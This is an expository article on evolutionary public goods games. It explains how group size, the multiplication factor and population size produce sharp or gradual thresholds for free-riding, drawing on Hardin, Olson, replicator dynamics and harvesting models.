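# The tragedy of the commons as a phase transition: group size and the onset of free-riding in evolutionary games

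## Public goods, free-riding and the language of phase transitions

A public goods game is a model of a shared project that benefits everyone in a group, including members who did not pay for it. In a game with four players, each starts with one unit of money and decides, without consulting the others, whether to put it into a common pot. The organiser doubles the pot and splits it equally among all four, so a player who contributes one unit gets half a unit back from that contribution. The table shows how much a player gains or loses relative to the starting unit.

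| Other players who contribute | Gain from contributing | Gain from keeping the unit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1.5 |

Each player ends the round one unit richer if all four contribute, and gains nothing if nobody does. Yet in every row, a player earns half a unit more by keeping the unit than by contributing it. A player who keeps it while others contribute is a free-rider, and if all four reason this way, the pot stays empty.

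In evolutionary game theory, a large population plays many rounds of such a game, and its members copy whoever earns more. In many models, the population switches between mostly contributing and mostly free-riding when the return on contributions or the number of people sharing a pot crosses a threshold. Physicists took up these models in the 1990s and call this change a phase transition, the term they also use for heated iron losing its magnetism.

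### The rules in general

In this game, n players share one pot, and the organiser multiplies their contributions by r, the multiplication factor. A cooperator contributes one unit and a defector contributes nothing. In a group with k cooperators, each defector earns rk/n and each cooperator earns rk/n − 1. In *Statistical physics of human cooperation*, a review of the physics literature, Perc, Jordan and colleagues (2017) treat this game as the null model, to which other models add features such as punishment and reward.

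The game is a dilemma when r is between 1 and n. Because r is above 1, a group of cooperators does better than a group of defectors. But because r is below n, a contributor gets back less than one unit from each unit he or she contributes (the marginal return, r/n). Outside that range the conflict disappears, because contributing is wasteful when r is below 1 and the pot shrinks, and when r is above n contributors get back more than they put in even if no one else contributes.

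A defector's advantage depends on the comparison. A defector earns 1 − r/n more than it would have earned by contributing, which is half a unit in the four-player game. It earns a full unit more than a cooperator in the same group, because both receive the same share and only the cooperator contributed. Hauert and McAvoy (2024), in *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games*, stress that the gap between group-mates remains even when r is above n and any player would be better off contributing. This gap matters a great deal once players learn by looking at each other's earnings.

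### Hardin's pasture and Olson's large groups

*The Tragedy of the Commons*, by the ecologist Garrett Hardin (1968), popularized the phrase in its title. Hardin imagined a pasture open to all. A herdsman who adds an animal keeps all the proceeds from selling it, which Hardin counts as nearly +1. All the herdsmen share the damage from the extra grazing, so the owner bears only a fraction of −1. Every herdsman reasons the same way and keeps adding animals, which led Hardin to conclude that "freedom in a commons brings ruin to all."

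Taken literally, those numbers do not describe a tragedy, because a gain of 1 and a total loss of 1 cancel out. For a tragedy, the damage to the group must exceed the owner's gain. This is equivalent to the condition r > 1, because a herdsman who holds back one animal gives up one unit and saves the group r units, of which the herdsman's own share is r/n.

Hardin argued that a commons is defensible only at low population density. A plainsman 150 years before Hardin wrote could kill a bison, eat only the tongue and do no real harm, but with a few thousand bison left, the same act is appalling. He thought that as the population grows, people must replace the commons with private property or "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon". He gives no density at which this becomes necessary.

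In *The Logic of Collective Action*, the economist Mancur Olson (1965) disputed the assumption that people with a common interest will act on it. He argued that rational, self-interested members will not act, even when they all agree on the goal, unless the group is quite small or somebody coerces them or rewards them individually for helping. In a small group, one member may gain enough from the good to provide it alone, though even then the group usually ends up with too little of it. David Hume had made a similar point in 1739–40, when he wrote that two neighbours can agree to drain a meadow but a thousand cannot.

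Olson makes two claims about group size in his book. The first is that collective action declines gradually as groups grow: "the larger the group, the less it will further its common interests". The second is that there is a break between small groups, which may act, and large ones, which will not without outside incentives. Olson did not say how sharp the break is or where it falls, and the later mathematical models try to answer both questions.

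Olson also distinguished goods by what happens when newcomers arrive. Firms that keep a price high share a fixed volume of sales, so each new firm takes sales from the rest, whereas a lobby for lower taxes can admit any number of members without reducing anybody's benefit. The public goods game with a fixed r is closer to the sales case, because each extra player reduces everyone's share of a given contribution. If r grew in proportion to n, the marginal return would stay constant and this disadvantage of larger groups would disappear. Any claim that larger groups cooperate less therefore needs to specify what stays fixed as the group grows.

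Hardin's herdsmen take too much from a shared pasture, while Olson's union members contribute too little to a shared benefit. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* groups the two together, since restraint on a pasture is itself a kind of contribution. Dionisio and Gordo (2006), in *The tragedy of the commons, the public goods dilemma*, object to treating them as mirror images because only the pasture is rival, meaning that one person's use leaves less for others. Grass that one cow eats is gone, whereas a street lamp shines as brightly on a second passer-by. Competition within the group therefore carries a different weight in the two cases. The models that follow are mostly about contributing, and "tragedy" in them means the outcome in which nobody contributes. Their results apply to a fishery only if the extra competition for fish does not change them.

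When everyone defects, there is also no free-riding in the strict sense, because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, no good exists to ride on. Free-riding therefore requires that some players still cooperate.

### Copying instead of calculating

Hardin and Olson assumed people who work out their own interest. Players in evolutionary models need no such foresight. They see what others earn and tend to copy the successful, or, in the biological reading, successful types leave more offspring. Let x be the fraction of cooperators in the whole population. The replicator equation gives its rate of change:

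dx/dt = x(1 − x)(P_C − P_D)

Here P_C and P_D are the average payoffs of cooperators and defectors across all the groups they play in. The value of x rises when cooperators earn more on average than defectors and falls when they earn less. The factor x(1 − x) makes change fastest when the two strategies are equally common and stops it when one has died out. Equivalently, each strategy's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the population average. The average payoffs are easiest to compute in a well-mixed population, where groups form at random, so cooperators and defectors meet cooperators equally often.

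The replicator equation has no chance in it. Simulations usually start one level down, with individual players. One player, the focal player, compares payoffs with another, the model, and copies the model's strategy with probability

p = 1 / (1 + exp[−(P_model − P_focal)/K])

where K measures noise. In 1998 Szabó and Tőke, in *Evolutionary prisoner's dilemma game on a square lattice*, used this rule so that players would sometimes make irrational choices, and it has since become standard. Physicists call it the Fermi rule, after a formula of the same shape in the physics of electrons.

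Suppose a cooperator compares its payoff with that of a defector who earned one unit more. With K = 0.1, the cooperator almost certainly switches to defection. With K = 0.5, it switches about 88% of the time, and a defector making the reverse comparison still switches to cooperation about 12% of the time, even though the cooperator earned less. With K = 10, the cooperator switches about 52% of the time, which is close to a coin toss.

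Hauert and McAvoy derive the replicator equation from noisy imitation by letting the population grow without limit and giving payoffs only a slight effect on imitation. If payoffs have a stronger effect, the speed of change differs but the direction doesn't, so an infinite well-mixed population still comes to rest at the same values of x.

Perc and colleagues also describe an alternative to imitation, the logit rule, under which players compare their payoff with what they would earn by switching strategies rather than with another player's payoff. This is closer to how Hardin's herdsman reasons, and it can bring back a strategy that nobody currently plays. Most of the physics literature uses imitation, so its results depend partly on that choice.

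### Phases, jumps and memory

Iron illustrates most of the vocabulary of phase transitions. Below about 770 °C, the magnetic moments of the atoms in a small sample line up and the iron is magnetic. Above that temperature, they point in all directions and the magnetism disappears. The magnetisation is the order parameter, the quantity that distinguishes the two phases. The temperature is a control parameter because the experimenter sets it.

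In the games, the order parameter is usually the long-run value of x. The control parameters include r, n, the noise K and, in models with punishment, the size of the fine. In 1995, *Phase Transition in Evolutionary Games* applied tools from particle physics to clusters of cooperators on a grid, and inferred from the clusters' scaling that the population goes through a phase transition as the payoff to defection rises. Current work uses the same terms for populations without a grid. In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) plot the stationary fraction of cooperators against r/n for several group sizes and classify the transitions by shape.

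A phase transition can be continuous or discontinuous, depending on whether the order parameter jumps. Iron's transition is continuous because its magnetisation, the order parameter, shrinks smoothly as the metal warms, reaches zero at the critical temperature and stays there. Just below that temperature, the magnetisation is proportional to a power of the distance from it, and that power is called a critical exponent. Halving the distance halves the magnetisation if the exponent is 1 but lowers it by only about 29% if the exponent is 1/2, in which case the magnetisation falls more and more steeply as the iron nears the critical temperature.

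Physicists care about exponents because very different systems can share them. Perc and colleagues report that continuous transitions in cooperation models most often have the exponents of directed percolation, a standard model of spreading and extinction.

In a discontinuous transition, a system's state jumps. This can happen in a bar of cool iron when an external field magnetises it in one direction and is then weakened and reversed. For a while the bar keeps its old direction, although the new one would now be more stable, and then it flips. During that time the bar is in a metastable state, which lasts a long time but ends if there is a large enough disturbance. If the field is turned back, the bar flips again at a different field strength. Between those two strengths, the magnetisation depends on the field's past values as well as its present one, which is called hysteresis.

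If a public goods game showed hysteresis, a group that lost cooperation when it grew from eight members to twelve might not recover it on shrinking back to eight. But a jump can occur without hysteresis. Llabrés and colleagues find that the plain game in a well-mixed population jumps from full defection to full cooperation at r = n, with no range on either side in which both outcomes are stable.

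An absorbing state is one that imitation alone cannot leave, and iron has no good counterpart to it. Once the last cooperator has switched, there are no cooperators left to copy, so x stays at 0. Likewise, x stays at 1 once the last defector has switched. If players occasionally try the other strategy at random, neither state is absorbing.

Hauert and McAvoy note that in a finite population without random experimenting, chance eventually leads every run to all cooperators or all defectors. These states are absorbing, so the long-run value of x, taken literally, would be 0 or 1 even in a game where the two strategies can coexist for a very long time. Simulators measure the steady level of x before the population reaches either state, and the mixture they measure is metastable. Hauert and McAvoy call the time to absorption "astronomical" when payoffs strongly influence which strategies spread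 and the game favours whichever strategy is rare.

In *Finite size effects in the dynamics of opinion formation*, Toral and Tessone model people switching between two opinions and report that the average time between switches grows exponentially with the number of people. Doubling the population roughly squares the wait, so a state that lasts months in a village could last longer than a lifetime in a city.

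### Group size, population size and sharpness

Group size n and population size Z are easy to confuse. If ten thousand people play in groups of four, n = 4 and Z = 10,000. Changing n alters the incentives because it changes how many players share each contribution, while changing Z with n fixed leaves the rules of each game alone and mainly changes how much chance matters. Perc and colleagues describe simulations with groups of five on square grids between 400 and 7,200 players wide, or 160,000 to almost 52 million players in total.

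When the whole population shares one pot, group size equals population size. Hauert and McAvoy show that imitation then drives cooperation out even if r is larger than n, so that anyone who contributes makes a profit. Everybody receives the same share, so each defector is ahead of each cooperator by the cost of contributing, and people tend to copy whoever is ahead. With K = 0.5 and a cost of one unit, the next change is about seven times as likely to remove a cooperator as to add one. Random sorting into many smaller groups avoids this, because cooperators then sometimes play in groups without defectors, and defectors in groups without cooperators.

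Group size is also a whole number. A formula may put the critical group size at 6.4, but real groups have six or seven members. Researchers therefore can't approach the critical point by changing n in tiny steps, as they can with temperature, or measure a critical exponent that way at fixed r. They usually fix n, vary r or the noise smoothly, and repeat this for other values of n. When they describe group size as "driving" a transition, they are generally comparing separate curves, one for each n.

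In physics, a true phase transition can occur only in a system of unlimited size, as Toral and Tessone note. In a finite population with some random switching, the average outcome depends on finitely many probabilities that each vary smoothly with r, so the average also varies smoothly, and any apparent jump is a steep crossover. In one opinion model they review, the width of the crossover is inversely proportional to the square root of the population size, so it is about 32 times narrower for a million people than for a thousand.

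When Toral and Tessone restricted discussion in that model to neighbours on a grid, the transition point kept moving towards zero as the population grew, so an infinite population would have no transition. Every finite population they simulated still had a clear one. They conclude that insisting on the infinite limit can hide a real change of behaviour in societies, which have millions of people at most. *Around the gap between sociophysics and sociology* (2007) goes further, arguing that the standard theory of phase transitions does not cover social systems because they are finite and never reach equilibrium.

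That objection applies most strongly to critical exponents, which are defined only in the infinite limit, and much less to the observation that cooperation collapses between one group size and the next. Simulations at several population sizes Z are needed to tell whether a crossover sharpens around a fixed point or shifts as the population grows. *Opinion dynamics on social proximity disordered networks* (2026) does this for opinions, plotting a statistic called the Binder cumulant for each population size and estimating the critical point from where the curves cross.

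## The simplest threshold: group size against the return on contributions

In a large well-mixed population, the critical group size of the public goods game equals the multiplication factor r. Everyone ends up contributing if groups are smaller than r, and nobody does if they are larger.

### Why the mix of strategies drops out

Take one player and fill the other n − 1 places in the group at random. Perc, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues (2013), in *Evolutionary dynamics of group interactions on structured populations*, spell out the usual assumption: the co-players are a random sample from an infinite population. Each of them is then a cooperator with probability x, whatever the focal player does, and the focal player meets (n − 1)x cooperators on average. A defector's average payoff is

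P_D = r(n − 1)x/n

If the player cooperates, the pot holds one more unit and the player is one unit poorer:

P_C = r[(n − 1)x + 1]/n − 1

Subtracting the first from the second gives

P_C − P_D = r/n − 1

The threshold does not depend on the fraction of cooperators, because a contribution returns r/n to the person who made it whether or not the other members contribute. *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks* (2026) gives the same threshold for players who calculate their payoffs instead of copying others.

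When r/n is above 1, cooperators earn more on average than defectors, even though a defector always earns one unit more than a cooperator in the same group. A cooperator's group contains, on average, one more cooperator than a defector's group, namely the cooperator itself. That extra contribution returns r/n to each member, so the cooperator gets back more than the one unit it contributed.

The replicator equation becomes

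dx/dt = x(1 − x)(r/n − 1)

and its solution is

x/(1 − x) = [x₀/(1 − x₀)] e^((r/n − 1)t)

where x₀ is the starting fraction. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore grows exponentially if n is below r and shrinks exponentially if n is above r. Any starting mix ends at x = 1 in the first case and x = 0 in the second. At n = r the exponent is zero, so x stays wherever it started.

Hintze and Adami (2012), in *Punishment in Public Goods games leads to meta-stable phase transitions and hysteresis*, call this jump a first-order, or discontinuous, transition when the population is infinite and the mutation rate approaches zero. Only the ratio of r to n matters, so the curves for different group sizes should coincide when x is plotted against r/n. Llabrés and colleagues find that they do, both in the equation and in simulations with 12,000 players.

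The game has no metastable state, unlike the iron bar in a reversed field, so there is no hysteresis as long as a few cooperators survive for others to copy when the groups shrink again. But change is slow near the threshold. In *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks*, Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues (2020) calculate how long a population takes to go from an even split to a single remaining player of the losing strategy. In the time units of the equation above, this takes ln(Z − 1)/|r/n − 1|. For Z = 1,000 players, that is about 14 units when r/n = 1.5 and 691 units when r/n = 1.01.

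Over a short time, the share of cooperators therefore rises smoothly with r/n instead of jumping. After 20 units of time, a population that began evenly split has 0.7% cooperators at r/n = 0.75, 27% at 0.95, 73% at 1.05 and 99% at 1.25. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues point out that real interactions last for a limited time, so a gradual decline of cooperation in data does not rule out a sharp threshold.

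### Groups of two, three and four

With r = 3, the threshold falls at groups of three. The table shows average payoffs when half the population cooperates.

| Group size n | Marginal return r/n | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff | Long-run x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | stays at 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.875 | 1.125 | 0 |

The population's average payoff is 1 in every row. Each unit contributed produces three units for the group, so the average is (r − 1)x whatever the group size. Group size affects only how the two strategies share the proceeds, but that share determines which strategy spreads. After enough copying, players in pairs earn 2 each, while players in groups of four earn nothing. Pairs take about 9 time units to go from half to 99% cooperators. Groups of four take twice as long to fall from half to 1%, because their r/n is only half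 as far from 1.

People usually belong to groups of several sizes at once. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues extend the calculation to players who use the same strategy in all their groups and compare their average payoff per game. Cooperation then wins if the average of r/n over a player's games is above 1. Suppose half the games are in pairs and half in groups of five. The average of 1/n is 0.35, so the critical r is 1/0.35, or about 2.86. This is well below the mean group size of 3.5 because small groups weigh more in an average of 1/n. With r = 3, these players would contribute even in their groups of five, where each unit returns only 0.6 to the contributor, but they would stop contributing there if they could choose separately for each group.

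### Small populations

The calculation so far treats the population as infinite, so that one player's strategy makes no difference to the pool from which the co-players come. In a population of Z players with i cooperators, it does. A cooperator draws its co-players from Z − 1 others who include i − 1 cooperators. For a defector, the Z − 1 others include all i of them. A cooperator therefore meets slightly fewer cooperators, by (n − 1)/(Z − 1) on average, and each missing one costs it r/n. *Social welfare optimisation in well-mixed and structured populations* (2025) works out the payoffs exactly, and for a contribution of one unit the difference is

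P_C − P_D = (r/n) × (Z − n)/(Z − 1) − 1

The number of cooperators has cancelled again. Setting the difference to zero gives the critical multiplication factor:

r_c = n(Z − 1)/(Z − n)

For groups of five in a population of 100, r_c = 5 × 99/95, or about 5.21 instead of 5. The correction is small unless the group is a sizable fraction of the population.

| Population size Z | Critical r for groups of five |
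|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5.02 |
| 100 | 5.21 |
| 20 | 6.33 |
| 10 | 9 |
| 6 | 25 |
| 5 | none |

r_c diverges because a contribution benefits everyone in the group as much as it benefits the contributor. A randomly chosen rival is in the same group with probability (n − 1)/(Z − 1), which is close to zero in a large population. When the whole population is one group, as in the single shared pot that Hauert and McAvoy describe, this probability is 1. The rival's gain then cancels the contributor's, and the difference stays at −1 however large r is.

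In the narrow range between r = n and r = r_c, a player maximizing their own payoff would contribute, but imitation still eliminates cooperators. With n = 5, Z = 100 and r = 5.1, a contributor gets back 1.02 for each unit contributed but earns less than the average defector.

Wardil and Amaral (2017), in *Cooperation in public goods games*, have the same condition, solved for group size. Cooperators do better than defectors if

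n < Zr/(Z + r − 1)

which tends to r in a large population. For r = 3 and Z = 100 the right-hand side is 2.94, so the tie at groups of three goes to the defectors.

A small population also blurs the jump. Suppose players compare average payoffs under the Fermi rule with noise K, and write D for P_C − P_D. Because D is the same at every x, each change in the population is e^(D/K) times as likely to add a cooperator as to remove one. A population that starts evenly split then ends up all cooperators with probability

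1/(1 + e^(−DZ/2K))

With K = 0.5, groups of five and a population of 100, this probability is 10% at r = 5.10, 50% at 5.21 and 90% at 5.33. With a population of 1,000, it rises from 10% to 90% between r = 5.009 and 5.031. The crossover narrows in proportion to 1/Z, faster than the 1/√Z narrowing in the opinion model that Toral and Tessone review.

At r = 5, cooperators win in fewer than 2% of runs at either population size. The threshold moves closer to 5 as the population grows, but the crossover narrows at the same rate, so the odds at r = 5 never become even. A simulation at r = n that almost always ends in defection is therefore consistent with the theory.

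### What stays fixed as groups grow

A critical group size of r assumes that r stays the same when members join. This assumption is reasonable when the prize or yield depends only on what people put in. For example, if ten people contribute a total of ten units to a fund that triples its money, the fund pays out 30 units whether ten or twenty people share them.

Wardil and Amaral use this assumption for groups that shrink during play because players leave at random after each round and do not return. With r = 8, groups that start with ten members, a population of 100 and a limit of ten rounds, the critical size is about 7.5. If each player stays for another round with probability 0.77, the group has on average 7.7 members in the second round and 6.0 in the third, and from then on cooperators earn more than defectors. A lone cooperator's chance of taking over the population is highest when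 the probability of staying is about 0.77. If players almost always stay, the rounds run out while the group is still too large, and if they leave too readily, the group dissolves before cooperators can profit from its small size. Cooperators in this model never reciprocate or punish, so their advantage comes only from the group's shrinking.

Other goods grow with the number of people who share them. If r rises in proportion to n, so that r = mn, the payoff difference in a large population is m − 1 at every group size, so there is no critical size. With m = 0.6, for example, defection always wins. Many laboratory designs fix r/n in this way, and for them the model predicts no effect of group size. The payoff from full cooperation still grows with the group. Each member earns 0.6n − 1, which is 1.4 in a group of four and 8.6 in a group of sixteen. The payoff difference that drives imitation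 does not depend on this payoff, though real people may well respond to it.

In a small population, a critical group size reappears even with r/n fixed, because a contribution also benefits the contributor's rivals in the group. With a marginal return r/n of 1.2 and a population of 100, cooperators lose to defectors once groups have 18 or more members.

In between, r might grow with n but more slowly. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues use a power law, which here reads r = a·n^g. The marginal return is a·n^(g−1), and it equals 1 at

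n = a^(1/(1−g))

For a = 3 and g = 0.5, r is three times the square root of n, so the critical size is 3² = 9. The table compares marginal returns under the three assumptions. Cooperation beats free-riding wherever the return is above 1.

| Group size n | r = 3 | r = 0.6n | r = 3√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.50 | 0.60 | 2.12 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 1.50 |
| 9 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 16 | 0.19 | 0.60 | 0.75 |

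The critical size is extremely sensitive to g. With a = 3, it is 9 at g = 0.5, about 16 at g = 0.6, 243 at g = 0.8 and 59,049 at g = 0.9. To predict the size at which a real group stops cooperating, we would need to know very precisely how the value of its public good grows with membership, and nobody has measured this precisely enough for most public goods.

If g is above 1, the effect of size reverses. With a = 0.25 and g = 1.5 the threshold is still 16, but groups smaller than 16 defect and larger ones cooperate, because each new member raises the multiplier by more than enough to offset dividing the return among more people. The multiplier is unlikely to keep growing this way indefinitely. *Group-size dependent synergy in heterogeneous populations* (2022) notes that earlier studies of group size generally kept r the same for all groups, and instead uses an r that rises with size up to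 a ceiling. With any ceiling, cooperation fails in large enough groups. If r can never exceed 20, for example, the marginal return is below 1 in every group of more than 20.

Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to infer how r depends on n from co-authorship in the journals of the American Physical Society. They assumed that researchers join teams of each size in proportion to the marginal return there, and that hard-working and idle co-authors do equally well on average. In the curves they obtained, which no single power law can fit, the benefits of collaborating dominate in small teams, while the drawbacks of having too many co-authors make r fall exponentially in large ones. But because the method assumes that both strategies coexist at equal payoffs, it cannot be used to determine whether any real team is above or below its critical size.

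### Harvesters of a shared stock

A herdsman or a fishing crew has more than two options, because each can take a little more or a little less. The standard model of a fishery, which *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026) traces to Gordon and Schaefer, combines variable effort with logistic growth. The stock grows fastest at half the level the sea can support and stops growing when it reaches that level.

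Let B be the stock as a fraction of that full level, and let E be the total fishing effort, in units such that E = 1 would eventually wipe out the stock. Growth per fish is proportional to 1 − B and the catch per fish is proportional to E, so the stock settles where the two balance:

B = 1 − E

A harvester's catch is proportional to his or her own effort e and to the stock. If effort costs nothing, the harvester's profit is, in suitable units,

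e(1 − E)

Gilles, Mallozzi and Messalli (2021), in *Emergent Collaboration in Social Purpose Games*, study the same payoff function as a model of the tragedy of the commons. At its Nash equilibrium, the point at which no harvester can gain by changing effort alone, a small increase in e brings in 1 − E from the extra effort and loses e because the stock shrinks. Setting these equal gives e = 1/(n + 1) for each of n harvesters. Together they earn n/(n + 1)². The most they could earn is 1/4, with a total effort of 1/2, so the fraction of the maximum that they achieve is

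4n/(n + 1)²

| Harvesters n | Stock left | Total profit as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 100% |
| 2 | 1/3 | 89% |
| 3 | 1/4 | 75% |
| 5 | 1/6 | 56% |
| 10 | 1/11 | 33% |
| 100 | 1/101 | 4% |

Outcomes worsen steadily as harvesters join, but no particular group size separates success from failure. The largest single loss, about 14 percentage points, comes when the third harvester joins.

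A constant cost per unit of effort leaves the profit column unchanged, since it shrinks the equilibrium profit and the maximum by the same factor. *Cooperative and coalition games*, a set of lecture slides from the University of Helsinki, includes such a cost and lists losses of 11.1% for two equally efficient fishing nations and 66.9% for ten, which match the formula. The cost does protect the fish, however. If fishing stops paying once the stock is down to 20% of its full level, ten harvesters leave 27%, and no number of them will push it below 20%, so the fish survive even when nobody makes any money.

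The decline is smooth because the return on effort falls as effort rises. Each harvester's best level of effort lies between zero and the maximum, and one more competitor changes it only slightly. In the public goods game, the return on a contribution is constant, so a player does best by contributing either everything or nothing. A small change in n can therefore switch every player's best choice from one to the other at the same time.

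A threshold reappears when harvesters can sign agreements. In the Helsinki slides, equally efficient nations can join a single body that manages their fishing, but the members stay in only if there are two nations. With three or more, each does better by leaving, and all end up fishing separately. Total profit drops from 100% of the maximum with two nations to 75% with three. This result depends on timing. When Gilles and colleagues let the members commit to a catch before the outsiders choose theirs, a group of five out of eight can remain stable. But the outsiders fish harder in response, so total profit rises only from 40% to 44% of the maximum.

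The smooth decline also assumes that harvesters calculate their best level of effort instead of copying others. All harvesters earn the same profit per unit of effort, so as long as that profit is positive, whoever puts in the most effort earns the most. If harvesters who share one stock copy the highest earner, they will keep increasing their effort until the profit is gone, even if there are only two of them. The same problem arises in the public goods game when the whole population forms one group.

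Some harvesting models do have a critical size. *Harvesting the Commons* (Dasgupta, Mitra and Sorger, 2018) analyses consumers who harvest a renewable resource over time. When the population is small relative to harvesting costs, they take the collectively optimal amount without any management, because the resource is not scarce and one person's harvest leaves the others no worse off. Above a critical ratio of population to cost, they overexploit the resource. The critical ratio is higher for more productive ecosystems, so a crash in productivity or a fall in harvesting costs can cause overexploitation even if the population stays the same. This threshold fits Hardin's plainsman, who did no harm while bison were plentiful, better than the steady decline in the table does.

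### How individual payoffs shrink

If n people cooperate and split a fixed total, each gets a share proportional to 1/n. Gros (2022), in *Generic catastrophic poverty when selfish investors exploit a degradable common resource*, argues that selfish users typically get something proportional to 1/n², which he calls catastrophic poverty. This is consistent with the harvesting game, where each of ten selfish harvesters earns 1/121, compared with 1/40 for each of ten who cooperate.

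In general, let P be the return on a unit of investment, which falls as total investment rises, and let c be the cost of a unit. A user who invests e earns e(P − c). The user's payoff is highest when the gain from one more unit, P − c, equals the loss that unit causes by lowering P on everything the user has already invested. That loss is e times the magnitude of P's slope, so the user's payoff is e² times that magnitude. If total investment approaches a finite level as the number of users n grows, each user's e is proportional to 1/n and each payoff to 1/n². The total payoff therefore falls as 1/n, as it does in the harvesting game when n is large.

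The claim holds for users with similar costs, but "generic" in the title slightly overstates it. Total investment has to stay finite, which in Gros's main model requires costs above zero. If P = e^(−E), where E is total investment, and costs are zero, each of the n users invests one unit and earns e^(−n), far less than 1/n². Gros sets this case aside, arguing that real costs are never exactly zero. When costs differ between users, the proof covers only those with average costs or higher, which he estimates is typically about half of them.

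A few users with much lower costs can avoid becoming poor. Gros simulated 18 users with an average cost of 0.167. Together they earned 0.040, which is 17% of the 0.231 they could have earned by coordinating. The harvesting formula gives 20% for 18 users. When he added one user with a cost of 0.10, three of the original users dropped out, and the newcomer earned 0.035, more than the remaining fifteen combined. In a commons with such low-cost users, the total payoff need not vanish as n grows, though most users still become poor.

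In all these cases the decline with n is gradual. The exception in Gros's model occurs under strong economies of scale, where each further unit of investment costs a user much less than the one before. A newcomer then cannot enter with a small investment, although established users with the same costs remain profitable. When an established user's costs rise past a limit, its investment drops from a substantial level straight to zero.

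## Goods with increasing, diminishing or all-or-nothing returns

In the standard public goods game, every contribution adds r units to the pot, no matter how many other members have contributed. Hauert, Michor and colleagues (2006) drop this assumption in *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*. In one of their examples, a yeast cell secretes an enzyme that breaks down food outside the cell, so its neighbours can eat the food too. The first cell's enzyme may save the group from starvation. Each further contribution helps less, and once the cells have all they can eat, more enzyme adds nothing. Some chemical reactions, by contrast, speed up more than in proportion to the amount of enzyme, so each contribution adds more than the last.

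In the model, the first cooperator in a group adds r units to the pot, the second adds rδ, the third rδ², and so on. With r = 5 and δ = 0.9, three cooperators add 5 + 4.5 + 4.05 = 13.55 units, instead of the 15 they would add in the standard game, where δ = 1. The group still splits the pot equally among its n members, and each cooperator still gives up one unit. Hauert and colleagues call δ < 1 discounting and δ > 1 synergy.

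### The payoff difference

Suppose j of a player's n − 1 co-players cooperate. A player who cooperates too adds rδ^j to the pot, gets back 1/n of it and pays one unit. The advantage of cooperating is therefore rδ^j/n − 1, averaged over the possible values of j. In random groups, each co-player multiplies the player's addition by δ with probability x and leaves it unchanged with probability 1 − x. On average, that is a factor of 1 + (δ − 1)x for each co-player. The n − 1 co-players are independent, so the factors multiply:

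P_C − P_D = (r/n)(1 + (δ − 1)x)^(n−1) − 1

In the standard game, x drops out of this difference. Here it stays, so a strategy can do well when rare and badly when common, or the reverse. When cooperators are rare, the bracket is 1 and they spread if

r > n

which is the old threshold. When almost everyone cooperates, the bracket is δ, and full cooperation is stable if

r > n/δ^(n−1)

The two strategies earn the same at

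x* = [1 − (n/r)^(1/(n−1))]/(1 − δ)

provided this value lies between 0 and 1. There is never more than one such point, because the payoff difference either always falls or always rises as x grows. That leaves four possible outcomes, and Hauert and colleagues illustrate all of them with groups of five.

| δ | r | Long-run outcome | Corresponding game |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 10/3 | Nobody cooperates | Prisoner's dilemma |
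| 3/4 | 10 | 64% cooperate | Snowdrift game |
| 4/3 | 10/3 | Everyone cooperates if more than 32% do at the start, otherwise nobody | Coordination game |
| 4/3 | 10 | Everyone cooperates | By-product mutualism |

The snowdrift game takes its name from two drivers stuck on either side of a snowdrift. Each would rather shovel than stay stuck, but would most like the other to do the shovelling. In by-product mutualism, contributors gain more than they give up, and the benefit to others is a side effect.

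With δ below 1, each additional cooperator adds less value than the last, so cooperation can spread only part of the way. As r increases, x rises from 0 at r = n to 1 at r = n/δ^(n−1), a transition that Llabrés and colleagues classify as continuous. With δ above 1, each additional cooperator adds more value than the last, and n/δ^(n−1) is below n. When r is between these two values, full cooperation and full defection are both stable, and the transition is discontinuous. In groups of five with δ = 1.2, a population with few cooperators needs r above 5 to begin cooperating, but once established, cooperation persists until r drops below 2.41. Llabrés and colleagues' simulations agree closely with the equation in both cases.

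The standard game, with its jump but no region of two stable states, sits exactly on the border between the two. For δ below 1 and r just above n, the formula for x* reduces to

x* ≈ (r − n)/[n(n − 1)(1 − δ)]

The fraction of cooperators grows in proportion to the distance from the threshold, so the critical exponent is 1. The slope increases without limit as δ approaches 1. In groups of four, cooperation rises from zero to full as r increases from 4 to 5.49 when δ = 0.9, but from 4 to only 4.12 when δ = 0.99. The second case would be hard to distinguish from a jump in a simulation or experiment.

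### Diminishing returns and two critical sizes

Let r = 5 and δ = 0.9.

| Group size n | r needed for full cooperation | Long-run x | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.22 | 1 | 3.75 |
| 3 | 3.70 | 1 | 3.52 |
| 4 | 5.49 | 0.72 | 2.50 |
| 5 | 7.62 | 0 | 0 |

There are now two critical sizes. Full cooperation ends between three and four members, where n/δ^(n−1) passes 5, and cooperation of any kind ends at five, where n reaches r. Hauert and colleagues write the lower critical size as

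n_c = 1 + ln(n/r)/ln δ

Because n appears on both sides, one has to solve this numerically, which here gives about 3.7.

In groups of four, everyone would earn 3.30 if all cooperated, but the population settles at a payoff of 2.50. Hauert (2005), in the online tutorial *Synergy and Discounting of Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, describes the mixed state in general as still a dilemma, though a milder one. In groups of five, cooperators have no disadvantage while they are very rare, so they die out slowly. A population that starts evenly split takes more than 250 time units to fall to 1% cooperators, compared with 18 for groups of four in the standard game with r = 3.

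With r = 5, cooperation passes through only one intermediate level as groups grow, so the decline hardly looks gradual. A larger r allows intermediate levels at more group sizes. With r = 20 and the same δ, everyone cooperates in groups of up to eight. Then x falls to 0.95 in groups of nine, 0.74 in groups of ten, 0.45 in groups of twelve, 0.20 in groups of fifteen and 0 in groups of twenty. This resembles Olson's gradual decline, although it has a sharp threshold at each end.

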